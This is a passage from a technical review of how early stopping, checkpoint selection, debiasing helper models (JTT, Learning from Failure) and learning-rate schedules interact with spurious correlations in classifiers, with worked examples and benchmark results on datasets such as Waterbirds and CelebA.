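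Whether it would learn the feature given more time depends partly on how many conflicting examples there are. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses this in a simplified setting. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ (the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule), so neither number is informative alone. The third number is the spurious feature and equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of examples. The network has two layers and trains on fresh examples at every step, so it can't memorise any.

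They proved that if $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, the network ends up relying completely on the spurious feature. Its accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones. This happens even with enough training to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent.

The proof tracks the strength of each feature in the network's parameters. At first both features grow by a constant factor per step, but the spurious one gets a head start because it is visible in a single number. The network soon classifies the aligned examples with high confidence, and their loss falls almost to zero. Those examples had provided nearly all of the training signal, including the part from which the network could have learned XOR, so the intended feature stops growing while it is still tiny.

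Larger values of $\lambda$ lead to a different outcome. In simulations with $d=100$, the spurious feature grew and then shrank, and around step 500 some neurons began to pick up XOR. With enough conflicting examples, the network eventually classified both kinds correctly. Some neurons still represented the spurious feature, though, so "unlearning" may be too strong a word for what happens during the dip.

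For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar also derived how long the intended feature takes to overtake the spurious one:

$$\tau^{*}=\frac{\ln\left(\sqrt{\gamma}/s_0\right)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

Here $s_0$ is the initial strength of the intended feature and $\tau^{*}$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With $s_0=0.01$, the formula gives a $\tau^{*}$ of about 18 for $\lambda=5\%$ and about 103 for $\lambda=0.5\%$, so making the conflicting examples ten times rarer makes the wait more than five times longer. The formula leaves out most of what happens in a real network, so only the direction of the effect is likely to carry over. Even so, a developer who doesn't know the share of conflicting examples can't tell whether a network needs more time or will realistically never learn the intended feature.

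### Ranking checkpoints and ending the run

A patience rule uses the same metric to decide when to stop training and to rank the checkpoints. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested whether a metric that is good for one is also good for the other. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a ResNet-50 on two sets of photographs. They compared choosing the best checkpoint by that metric after a complete run with stopping after 20 epochs without improvement. They measured the gap between the chosen checkpoint's test score and the best test score in the complete run, as a percentage of that best score.

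The table shows the 95th percentile of that gap for networks trained with cross-entropy, so 95% of runs did at least this well. Macro-F1 counts every class equally, however rare. "Same metric" means monitoring the validation version of the score in the first column.

| Data and target score | Validation loss, complete run | Validation loss, patience | Same metric, complete run | Same metric, patience |
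|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, accuracy | 12.5% | 17.1% | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 31.2% | 33.5% | 17.1% | 43.4% |
| Photographs, accuracy | 18.3% | 18.3% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Photographs, macro-F1 | 21.0% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

On the tabular data, the target metric was better than the loss for ranking checkpoints but worse for deciding when to stop, probably because accuracy moves in steps. The smallest of these datasets has 1,000 examples, which leaves about 135 for validation, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The stopping rule counts a tie as no improvement, and accuracy can easily stay level for 20 epochs while the network is still improving. On the photographs, the metric was much better for both purposes. No criterion was best in every case, and the ranking of the criteria changed with other training losses.

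Apicella and colleagues show that a patience rule can miss good checkpoints even without a spurious correlation, which they did not study. A developer worried about the dip is safer completing the planned run, saving the checkpoints and choosing among them afterwards. This keeps the later models available, but a biased criterion may still reject them.

### How Just Train Twice uses an early stop

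Some debiasing methods train a helper model, then a final model that learns from the helper's mistakes. The helper has to stop training while it still relies on the bias, but the final model has to train past that phase, so the two need different stopping criteria.

In JTT, Liu and colleagues stop the helper after a fixed number of epochs. The method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network for $T$ epochs.
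2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies into an error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set in which each example in $E$ appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example appears once.
4. Train a new network on this set.

The final network minimises

$$J_{\text{JTT}}(\theta)=\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{i\in E}L_i(\theta)+\sum_{i\notin E}L_i(\theta)$$

With $\lambda_{\text{up}}=1$ this is ordinary training. The learning rate and the strength of the $\ell_2$ penalty also affect how much the helper learns in $T$ epochs, and Liu and colleagues used the same values for both networks. They selected $T=60$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}=100$ on Waterbirds, and $T=1$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}=50$ on CelebA, through a search.

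The error set on Waterbirds contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). They made up 19.1% of the set, so the set had about 257 images. Repeating each image in the error set 100 times raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% of the training images to about 16%.

The helper did not separate conflicting from aligned examples cleanly, though. Slightly more than half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, which are aligned. Liu and colleagues suggest that the helper got these wrong because waterbirds on any background make up only 23% of the training images. Removing these aligned images from the error set nevertheless lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the original set with a random one from the same group instead lowered it only to 86%. The mix of groups in the error set therefore mattered much more than the particular images.

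In another experiment, the error set was updated during the second stage with the final network's mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs, but 77.1% with updates every 10. As the final network becomes less biased, its mistakes are less informative about the bias, so the method works better when it keeps the early model's mistakes.

### How Learning from Failure keeps its helper biased

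Learning from Failure (LfF) trains its helper and its final network side by side, and relies on a special loss instead of an early stop to keep the helper biased. For each batch, Nam and colleagues first update the helper with the generalised cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{GCE}}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

As before, $p$ is the probability of the correct label, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss, which determines the update, equals that of ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by $p^{\,q}$. At $q=0.7$, the factor is 0.93 for an example with $p=0.9$ and 0.20 for one with $p=0.1$. Harder examples therefore get less weight in the helper's training. Because the aligned examples are the easy ones early on, the helper specialises in the bias.

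The final network then trains on the same batch with ordinary cross-entropy, but with a weight on each example:

$$W=\frac{L_{\text{helper}}}{L_{\text{helper}}+L_{\text{final}}}$$

Both losses in this formula are cross-entropy. If the helper's loss on an aligned image is 0.01 and the final network's is 0.5, the weight is 0.02. If the helper's loss on a conflicting image is 5 and the final network's is again 0.5, the weight is 0.91.

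This works only if the helper is strongly biased. On Colored MNIST with 99% of images aligned, the method reached 74.0% accuracy on unbiased images, compared with 50.3% for ERM. When Nam and colleagues trained the helper with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy fell to 49.9%. On one version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, the same change lowered accuracy from 41.4% to 25.2%, slightly above ERM's 22.7%. A helper trained with ordinary cross-entropy also learns part of the intended feature, so its losses no longer distinguish the conflicting examples.

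LfF therefore has no helper stopping time to tune, but it has $q$ to tune instead. Nam and colleagues took $q=0.7$ from the paper that introduced the loss for training on wrongly labelled data. The best values on other researchers' datasets ranged from 0.1 to 0.75, as the previous section reported, so fixing $q$ at 0.7 is convenient but not reliable.

### How precisely the helper must stop

Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 epochs for JTT's helper on Waterbirds and found that the final model's worst-group accuracy dropped on either side of the 40 to 60 range. A helper trained too briefly makes many mistakes unrelated to the bias, while one trained too long also fits the conflicting examples, so the error set gradually empties.

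Pezeshki and colleagues quantified the effect of missing this window in earlier methods that infer groups from a helper classifier's mistakes and then train a robust model on those groups. On Waterbirds, such methods reached a worst-group accuracy of 79% when the helper was stopped at exactly the right epoch and 68% without early stopping. For comparison, ERM reached 61% and GroupDRO with human group labels reached 87%. Finding the right epoch required validation data with group labels. XRM, the method Pezeshki and colleagues propose, trains its helpers differently and needs no early stopping.

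Early stopping is only one way to limit what a helper learns. Pezeshki and colleagues list others, including a network with few parameters and a strong $\ell_2$ penalty. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020), Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych limit the data instead. For language tasks, they train a copy of the main model on a small random subset for several epochs and apply it to the remaining training examples. The helper can't have memorised those examples, so a confident mistake on one of them is better evidence that the example conflicts with the bias. But the developer must choose the size of the subset as well as the number of epochs. Each of these methods adds a setting that, like the stopping time, controls how much the helper learns.

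### Stopping rules that need no group labels

The simplest rule is to fix the number of epochs in advance. Nam and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on Colored MNIST, 200 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, 50 on CelebA and 90 on BAR. A misleading validation score can't affect a fixed number, so this rule is reasonable for a final model if the developer has other grounds for choosing the number. Fixing the number is much less safe for a helper. JTT's best values of $T$ were 60 on Waterbirds and 1 on CelebA, and the difference in dataset size explains only part of this gap. With the batch sizes that Liu and colleagues used, 60 epochs on Waterbirds amount to about 4,500 updates and one epoch on CelebA to about 1,270, at the same learning rate, so a developer who reused the number of updates from one dataset on the other would still be wrong by a factor of about 3.5.

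A developer could also stop training when the helper's accuracy on the training set levels off. On Waterbirds, a helper that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly. However, the developer doesn't know in advance what level to expect, and a helper can reach that level while making different errors from a background-only classifier. JTT's helper made 257 errors, for a training accuracy of 94.6%, but more than half of those errors were on aligned images.

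For a final model, the equivalent rule is to train until accuracy on the training set converges. This is easy to apply and avoids stopping in the dip. But a network can reach nearly 100% training accuracy by memorising the exceptions instead of learning the intended feature.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid picking a moment for the helper by using its whole loss history. They found that the share of conflicting training examples a helper identifies falls quickly as training continues, and at different speeds on Waterbirds and CelebA. A single checkpoint is therefore informative only for a limited time, which varies by dataset. The record of an example's loss at every epoch keeps the difference. Take these two invented histories:

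| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on an aligned example | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss on a conflicting example | 0.70 | 1.90 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

At epoch 5 the two examples look the same. Averaged over all five epochs, their losses are 0.17 and 0.78. More epochs with both losses near zero would lower both averages but not reverse their order, so exactly when the run ends matters much less.

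Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues sorted training examples into two clusters by loss history. On both datasets, the smaller cluster had a notably higher share of conflicting examples than the full training set. They use these clusters in their debiasing method, TAB. The approach assumes that conflicting examples are the minority, and it may also pick up examples that are hard for other reasons. Nam and colleagues compare the late learning of conflicting examples to how networks learn mislabelled ones. If the two have similar loss histories, clustering can't separate them.

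A moving average is a weaker form of the same idea. LfF smooths each example's loss by keeping 70% of the old value at every update, so less than 3% of the original value remains after ten updates. The smoothing makes the weights steadier, but it doesn't preserve information from early in training.

### Stopping without a validation set

Replacing a biased validation set with a stopping rule that doesn't need one gives conflicting examples no more weight. Such rules are meant to save data, since examples held back for validation are lost to training. They estimate how well the network would do on new examples from the same source as the training set. A biased validation set estimates the same thing, so in both cases conflicting examples count only for their share $r$ of that source.

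Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, work with gradients, which give the direction and size of each parameter's update. A gradient computed from a limited number of examples contains noise, and near the end of training it may contain little else. For each of the network's $D$ parameters, their rule compares the average gradient $g_k$ over a batch of $m$ examples with the estimated variance $s_k^2$ of the gradient from one example to the next. Training stops when

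$$1-\frac{m}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{g_k^2}{s_k^2}>0$$

If the true gradient were zero, each term $m\,g_k^2/s_k^2$ would be about 1 on average. Once the mean of these terms drops below 1, the remaining gradient looks like noise.

Rare conflicting examples are easy to mistake for noise under this rule. Suppose that, for one parameter, all conflicting examples have the same gradient and all aligned examples have zero gradient. Using the true variance, the parameter's expected term is $1+mr/(1-r)$, where $m$ is the batch size and $r$ is the fraction of examples that are conflicting. With batches of 64, this is 4.4 when 5% of the examples are conflicting but only 1.3 when 0.5% are, close to the value of 1 for pure noise. The rule averages this term with those of all the other parameters. Mahsereci and colleagues tested the rule on ordinary tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits and classifying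 breast cancer data, but not on data with a known spurious correlation.

Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Channel-Wise Early Stopping without a Validation Set via NNK Polytope Interpolation*, estimate accuracy directly. Their rule applies to convolutional networks, which process images through layers of parallel filters. Each filter's output is called a channel. For each channel, they predict every training example's label, without using that label, from the labels of other training examples with similar outputs in that channel. When the error rate of these predictions stops improving for a channel, they freeze that channel and keep training the others until all are frozen.

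On Waterbirds, a channel that responded only to the background would get about 95% of the predictions right on this test, because a waterbird on water would have mostly other waterbirds as neighbours. A channel that responded to the bird's shape and got 90% right would score lower, although it would be far more useful on waterbirds on land. Bonet and colleagues tested their rule on photographs of planes and ships, and matched the test performance of validation-based stopping with fewer training steps. Planes often appear against sky and ships on water, so a network could do well partly by recognising the background, and its performance on the test images would not reveal this.

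## Learning rates and when to cut them

The learning rate affects how much a network relies on the bias, and many developers use a validation score to decide when to lower the rate. A biased validation set can then affect training as well as the choice among finished models.

### What a schedule controls

At step $t$, training changes the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the average loss on the current batch and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. A larger rate magnifies the random differences between batches, so the loss often levels off at a noisy plateau until the developer lowers the rate. If the rate is much too large, training diverges.

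Four schedules are common. In the table, $\eta_0$ is the initial rate and $T$ is the planned number of steps.

| Schedule | Learning rate | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $\eta_0$ throughout | Nothing |
| Step cuts | Multiplied by a fixed factor at each cut | Epochs chosen in advance |
| Cosine decay | $\frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$ | The step count |
| Plateau rule | Multiplied by a fixed factor at each cut | A monitored score that stops improving |

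Only the plateau rule reacts to validation data during a run. Developers may still use validation data to choose the initial rate or when to make the cuts.

### The 2025 study of large rates

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at a range of constant learning rates. They raised the rate from run to run until a run diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy. Most runs used no $\ell_2$ penalty and continued until the network classified every training image correctly, so undertraining can't explain the differences between them. Results are usually averages over at least three random seeds.

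Two of their datasets pair images. In Double MNIST, the digit the model must identify sits beside a brighter digit that usually matches it. In MNIST-CIFAR, each photograph is paired with a digit that usually corresponds to its class. Examples that conflict with the bias made up 2.5% of the training data in Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, and 10% in MNIST-CIFAR and Corrupted CIFAR-10. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates. Accuracy is measured on unbiased images, except for CelebA, where it is worst-group accuracy. The Swin Transformer is an image network pretrained on another dataset.

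| Dataset | Network | Rates | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
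| CelebA | Swin Transformer | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. The effect was largest in the large networks on digit data, while a fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR gained only 0.1 points. On CelebA, the model still misclassified more than half of the worst group at the best learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues report a similar trend on Waterbirds.

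Other settings had nearly the same effect on accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, the best accuracy was 92.2% from tuning the learning rate, 91.2% from momentum, 90.3% from batch size and 89.7% from the $\ell_2$ penalty. Momentum carries part of each update into the next, so a value of 0.99 can enlarge the effective step about a hundredfold, and smaller batches make the gradient noisier. High momentum and smaller batches therefore act partly like a larger learning rate. Combining a high learning rate with an $\ell_2$ penalty raised the best accuracy to 94.3%.

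### Why a large rate might help

Barsbey and colleagues start from the stage when the network follows the bias and misclassifies the conflicting examples. A large learning rate makes the parameters and the network's output scores grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in its mistakes. If all scores are $k$ times larger, the cross-entropy loss on a misclassified example grows roughly in proportion to $k$, while the loss on a correctly classified example shrinks roughly as $e^{-\alpha k}$, where $\alpha$ is the original gap between the scores of the two classes.

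In a two-class task where 5% of examples conflict with the bias, a network that always follows the bias with a score gap of 2 gets 47% of its total loss from the conflicting examples. Tripling the scores raises those examples' share to 99%, so the next updates mostly correct those mistakes. This resembles the weighting in Learning from Failure, but needs no helper model. Barsbey and colleagues argue that with a small learning rate, the network can keep relying on the bias and memorise the exceptions.

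Their main evidence is a strong correlation between unbiased test accuracy and the largest share of the loss that came from conflicting examples at any point in training. A large learning rate could raise both without one causing the other.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, offer a different account of why networks rely on a bias. They show that a linear model needs smaller parameters to separate the training data when it combines a strong spurious feature with memorised noise than when it uses the intended feature, and that ordinary training tends towards such solutions. In their simulation, the model reached 100% training accuracy but stayed below 40% on test data with the correlation reversed, even after 50,000 epochs. They suggested that high learning rates might keep training away from such solutions,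 which should bring the losses on aligned and conflicting examples closer together. Barsbey and colleagues found that a high rate instead widened the gap on Double MNIST, where the average aligned loss was 0.95% of the conflicting loss at a low rate and 0.0007% at a high one. On Colored MNIST the ratio was almost the same at both rates, so those results do little to distinguish between the explanations.

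Noise in the updates may also matter. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that smaller batches reduced reliance on colour in two-class Colored MNIST. In their theory, training on small batches favours the intended feature, while computing each gradient from the full training set favours the shortcut. The theory assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features. The experiment varied the batch size, not the learning rate.

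### Earlier work on large initial rates

In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) added a small patch that indicated the class to most images in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% showed only the patch and 64% showed both. They trained one network at a learning rate of 0.1 for 30 epochs and then at 0.004, and another at 0.004 throughout.

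The network trained at a small learning rate learned to recognize the patch almost immediately, while the network with a large initial rate did so only after its rate was cut. After 60 epochs, the large-rate network classified 87.6% of unpatched validation images correctly, against 69.9% for the small-rate network. A network trained at the small rate on only 10,000 unpatched images reached 65%, and one trained on the full unpatched dataset reached 83%. The small-rate network trained with patches had apparently learned little about the objects in the patched images.

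This result may not carry over to backgrounds or colours. Li, Wei and Ma designed the patches so that a simple rule could not separate the classes, although a network could easily memorise them. Their theory predicts that a network trained at a large rate first learns patterns that a simple rule can capture, and learns more intricate ones after the rate is cut. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) similarly concludes that lowering the rate helps a network learn complex patterns. In Waterbirds the background is probably the simpler pattern, so on this account a large initial rate would favour the background and the cut would help the network learn the bird. Barsbey and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for simple biases, and neither 2019 paper tested a simple bias with group labels.

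### Where larger rates stop helping

Even on ordinary data, only some large rates are useful. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) trained networks at different initial rates, then continued at a small one. The best results came from a narrow band of initial rates just above the highest rate at which training still converged. In that band, the networks relied on fewer features, mainly the most relevant ones. At still higher rates, they gradually lost the ability to extract useful features.

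The clearest counter-evidence comes from networks pretrained on another dataset. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tuned seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. They tried learning rates of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, and ranked models by worst-group validation accuracy. The best rate on all four datasets was 0.0001 for ERM and 0.00001 for a method that samples every group equally often. Performance was more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting.

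The learning rates tested in the two studies overlap little, because 0.001 was the highest rate Idrissi and colleagues tried and the lowest in most of the 2025 study's ranges. Idrissi and colleagues also varied batch size and weight decay, so their results don't isolate the effect of the learning rate. The pretrained Swin Transformer in the 2025 study did better at higher rates, so the evidence on pretrained networks is mixed, and a developer who fine-tunes one can't assume that the largest stable rate is best.

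One possible reason a smaller rate can be better is that it causes less forgetting. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines a simplified two-layer network and finds that large fine-tuning rates erase pretrained features that the new task doesn't require. On Waterbirds, if the background is almost enough to predict the training labels, a large rate might erase bird features that the network needs to recognize waterbirds on land. This is a conjecture based on the result for the simplified network.

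The right rate also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, so a rate that works with one optimiser is a poor guide to the rate for another. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports better worst-group accuracy with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, than with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which of the two did better depended on the dataset, and the choice of optimiser mattered more than model size or batch size.

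### Finding the rate without group labels

Barsbey and colleagues did not test whether a developer using a biased validation set would have chosen their best learning rates. A rough calculation for the ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST suggests that the developer might have. Colour and digit are unrelated in the test set, so one image in ten is aligned. If the network classified all the aligned images correctly at every rate, its accuracy on conflicting images ranged from about 65% to 91%. On validation data with 2.5% conflicting images, that gain of about 26 points would add only 0.65 points to average accuracy, but the better rate would still rank first unless it lost more than about 0.7 points on aligned images.

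The experimental evidence is mixed. In the patch experiment of Li, Wei and Ma, the better schedule scored higher on validation data with patches, by 95.4% to 92.8%. Selecting by average accuracy also lost little in the ERM grids of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. But when Idrissi and colleagues selected by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points over the four datasets. Their search also covered batch size, weight decay and the stopping epoch, so the learning rate may account for only part of the loss.

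A developer could skip the score and use the highest learning rate at which training is stable. The 2025 study supports this, including for its pretrained Swin Transformer, but Idrissi and colleagues' pretrained networks often did best below the highest rate tried.

### How the rate changes a helper model's errors

A helper model should rely on the bias, so a learning rate that makes the final model more robust may make the helper less useful. Liu and colleagues used the same rate for both models when they ran JTT.

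*Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) measured what share of a helper model's errors on CelebA were bias-conflicting examples. The share fluctuated strongly with the learning rate. Even at a fixed rate, it varied by up to 4 percentage points with the network's random starting values. Developers without group labels can't calculate this share, so they can't tell which rate produces the most informative errors.

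Kim and colleagues replaced the single helper with a committee of 30 or 40 small classifiers, each trained on a different random subset of the data. They weighted each example by $1/(c+0.02)$, where $c$ is the share of the committee that classifies it correctly, so the weight ranges from about 1 when every member is right to 50 when every member is wrong. The committee identified conflicting examples more precisely than a single helper did, but its learning rate and the size of the subsets still need tuning.

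*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) included a plateau schedule among the options for its helper model on one dataset. It selected the helper with the largest gap between average and worst-group validation accuracy, and measuring that gap requires group labels.

### How a plateau rule can misfire

Suppose 5% of the validation images are conflicting, and a plateau rule multiplies the learning rate by 0.1 after ten epochs without a new best average accuracy.

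| Epoch | Aligned accuracy | Conflicting accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far | 97% | 20% | 93.15% |
| Ten epochs later | 94% | 50% | 91.8% |

If the average stays below 93.15% in between, the rule cuts the learning rate while the network is improving on the conflicting images. Each later update is then about a tenth as large for the same gradient. The score to beat remains 93.15%, so another ten epochs below it trigger a second cut, which leaves the rate at 1% of its original value. The network may then learn too slowly to improve much more on the conflicting images before the run ends.

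This example is inferred from known training curves, and its numbers are invented. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed the same dip in validation accuracy on Waterbirds, as described in the previous section, but they did not test a plateau rule. Cutting the learning rate also makes the updates less noisy, which could raise accuracy on both kinds of image, so the harm is plausible but not certain.

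Monitoring validation loss instead of accuracy might avoid the cut. If the average loss fell from 4 to 2 on the conflicting images and rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on the aligned ones, the overall loss would still fall, from 0.295 to 0.262. But if the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes, the loss could rise and trigger the cut anyway.

### Other ways to time a cut

There is almost no direct evidence on when to cut the learning rate under an unknown bias. Barsbey and colleagues ran two relevant tests with cuts at fixed steps. On Colored MNIST, a tenfold cut after 1,000 steps left the advantage of large initial rates intact. On CIFAR-10, they lowered the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 at different points, and a network that had trained for 1,000 steps (two epochs at their batch size) before the cut kept almost the full benefit of the large rate. If this held generally, a plateau rule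 that waits ten epochs would cut the rate too late to do much harm. But CIFAR-10 has no labelled bias, and the number of steps needed could be very different on Waterbirds.

A learning-rate schedule fixed in advance is the safest default, because a misleading validation score can't change it during the run. However, the developer must choose when to cut the rate without knowing how long the network needs to learn the intended feature.

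Training loss can trigger the cut instead. In their theoretical analysis, Li, Wei and Ma cut the rate when the loss falls below $\varepsilon+q\ln 2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance and $q$ is the share of examples without the pattern that the network learns first. A two-class network that guesses has a loss of $\ln 2$ per example, so the loss reaches this threshold when the network has learned the first pattern and is still guessing on the examples without it. A developer who doesn't know the bias can't calculate the threshold, because it depends on $q$.

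Waiting for the training loss to level off before cutting the learning rate avoids that problem. Conflicting examples contribute much of the loss late in training, so progress on them delays the cut. But memorising them also delays it, and the two look the same in the training loss.

A cut could also depend on accuracy in proxy groups. In the plateau example, the unweighted mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy rises from 58.5% to 72%, so a rule based on it would not cut the learning rate. The rule can work even if many images are in the wrong group. If a proxy group mixes conflicting images with typical aligned ones, its accuracy rises as long as more than 9.1% of its images are conflicting, which is less than twice their share of the whole set. However, the aligned images wrongly assigned to such a group are probably harder than typical ones, and a small group gives a noisy score that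 could trigger cuts by chance. None of the experiments above tests such a rule.

### Comparing checkpoints under a changing rate

When the learning rate changes during a run, checkpoints differ in rate as well as training time. Suppose a schedule cuts the rate at epoch 60 and the checkpoint from epoch 65 scores higher than the one from epoch 55. The extra training may have helped, or the smaller steps may have reduced the noise in the parameters. In the patch experiment, the cut also changed which feature the network was learning, so comparing checkpoints from before and after the cut would not isolate the effect of training time.

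The same problem affects comparisons between initial rates. On CIFAR-10 without patches, Li, Wei and Ma trained one network from an initial rate of 0.1 and another from 0.01, with cuts at epochs 60, 120 and 150. The network with the smaller rate was ahead until the first cut but finished with 84.9% accuracy, while the other reached 90.4%. A developer who compared them at epoch 50 would have dropped the network that ended up more accurate.

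A developer can compare candidates more fairly by training each one for the same short period at a low learning rate before scoring it, much as Sadrtdinov and colleagues did for different initial rates. This requires an extra run for each checkpoint, so the developer might test only a handful, spaced evenly through training.

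## Selecting by class accuracy alone

Selecting models by average accuracy on a biased validation set tends to favor the more biased model. But every validation example still has a class label, so a developer without group labels can measure accuracy on each class and base the selection criterion on those accuracies.

### Two criteria that need only ordinary labels

Let $\text{Acc}_y$ be the share of validation examples in class $y$ that a model classifies correctly, and $K$ the number of classes. Then

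$$\text{worst-class accuracy}=\min_y \text{Acc}_y,\qquad \text{class-balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_y \text{Acc}_y$$

Average accuracy weights each class by its size, while class-balanced accuracy weights all classes equally. The two are equal when all classes are the same size.

In the earlier example, model A classifies 99% of aligned and 10% of conflicting examples correctly, and model B classifies 92% and 85% correctly. Suppose a small class makes up 10% of the validation data and 40% of its examples are conflicting, while the large class has no conflicting examples.

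| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the small class | 63.4% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy on the large class | 99.0% | 92.0% |
| Average accuracy | 95.4% | 91.7% |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 63.4% | 89.2% |

Average accuracy selects A, while worst-class and class-balanced accuracy select B. But if 5% of the examples in each class are conflicting, A scores 94.55% on both classes and B scores 91.65%. The three accuracies are then equal for each model, so all three select A.

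The break-even share of conflicting examples for these two models was about 8.5%. If a model's accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples does not depend on the class, this threshold applies to all three criteria, but the share compared with it differs. Average accuracy uses the share in the whole validation set, which is 4% in the first example. Class-balanced accuracy uses the mean of the two classes' shares (20%), and worst-class accuracy uses the larger of the two (40%). In the second example, all three shares are 5%. The class criteria therefore help with the bias only if conflicting examples are more common in some classes than in others.

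### What the benchmark found

The main evidence comes from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, who trained over 10,000 models on images, text and medical data. For each model, they used each criterion to choose a checkpoint from the validation results recorded during training. They then compared that checkpoint's worst-group test accuracy with that of the best checkpoint, which they found using the test set and its group labels.

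The table gives the average loss in percentage points. The last column is the unweighted mean over the four datasets that Yang and colleagues mark as containing a spurious correlation: Waterbirds, CelebA, CXRMultisite and MetaShift.

| Criterion | All 12 datasets | Four with a spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Smallest accuracy difference between classes | 5.5 | 4.2 |
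| Average accuracy | 10.2 | 9.0 |

Worst-class accuracy was the best of 14 criteria, or tied for best, on 10 of the 12 datasets. Its lead over average accuracy was largest on two medical datasets, CheXpert (0.4 points lost, compared with 30.9 for average accuracy) and MIMICNotes (0.1 compared with 19.9). In both, the demographic attributes that define the groups are almost unrelated to the label, but one class is much larger than the other. These results show that the criterion handles unequal class sizes well, but they are little evidence of how well it handles spurious correlations.

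The task in MetaShift is to tell cats from dogs. Cats appear more often indoors and dogs outdoors, but the two classes are nearly equal in size. Selecting by worst-class accuracy lost 1.5 points and selecting by average accuracy lost 1.9, so the choice of criterion hardly mattered when there was no size difference to correct.

Selecting by worst-class accuracy also tends to favour models that predict the small class more readily, and these models raise more false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that, across models, worst-group accuracy was negatively correlated with worst-class precision (precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct). On CelebA, GroupDRO had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM (89.0% against 62.6%) but lower worst-class precision (61.5% against 76.4%).

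### Where the conflicting examples are

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) reports the group counts needed to check the condition on Waterbirds and CelebA. For CXRMultisite, which Yang and colleagues built from two collections of chest X-rays, the shares follow from its construction. The last two columns give the points lost in the benchmark.

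| Dataset | Conflicting share of each class in the validation set | Lost with worst-class accuracy | Lost with average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds 50%, waterbirds 50% | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| CelebA | Non-blond 51%, blond 6% | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CXRMultisite | Healthy 10%, pneumonia 10% | 6.9 | 8.2 |

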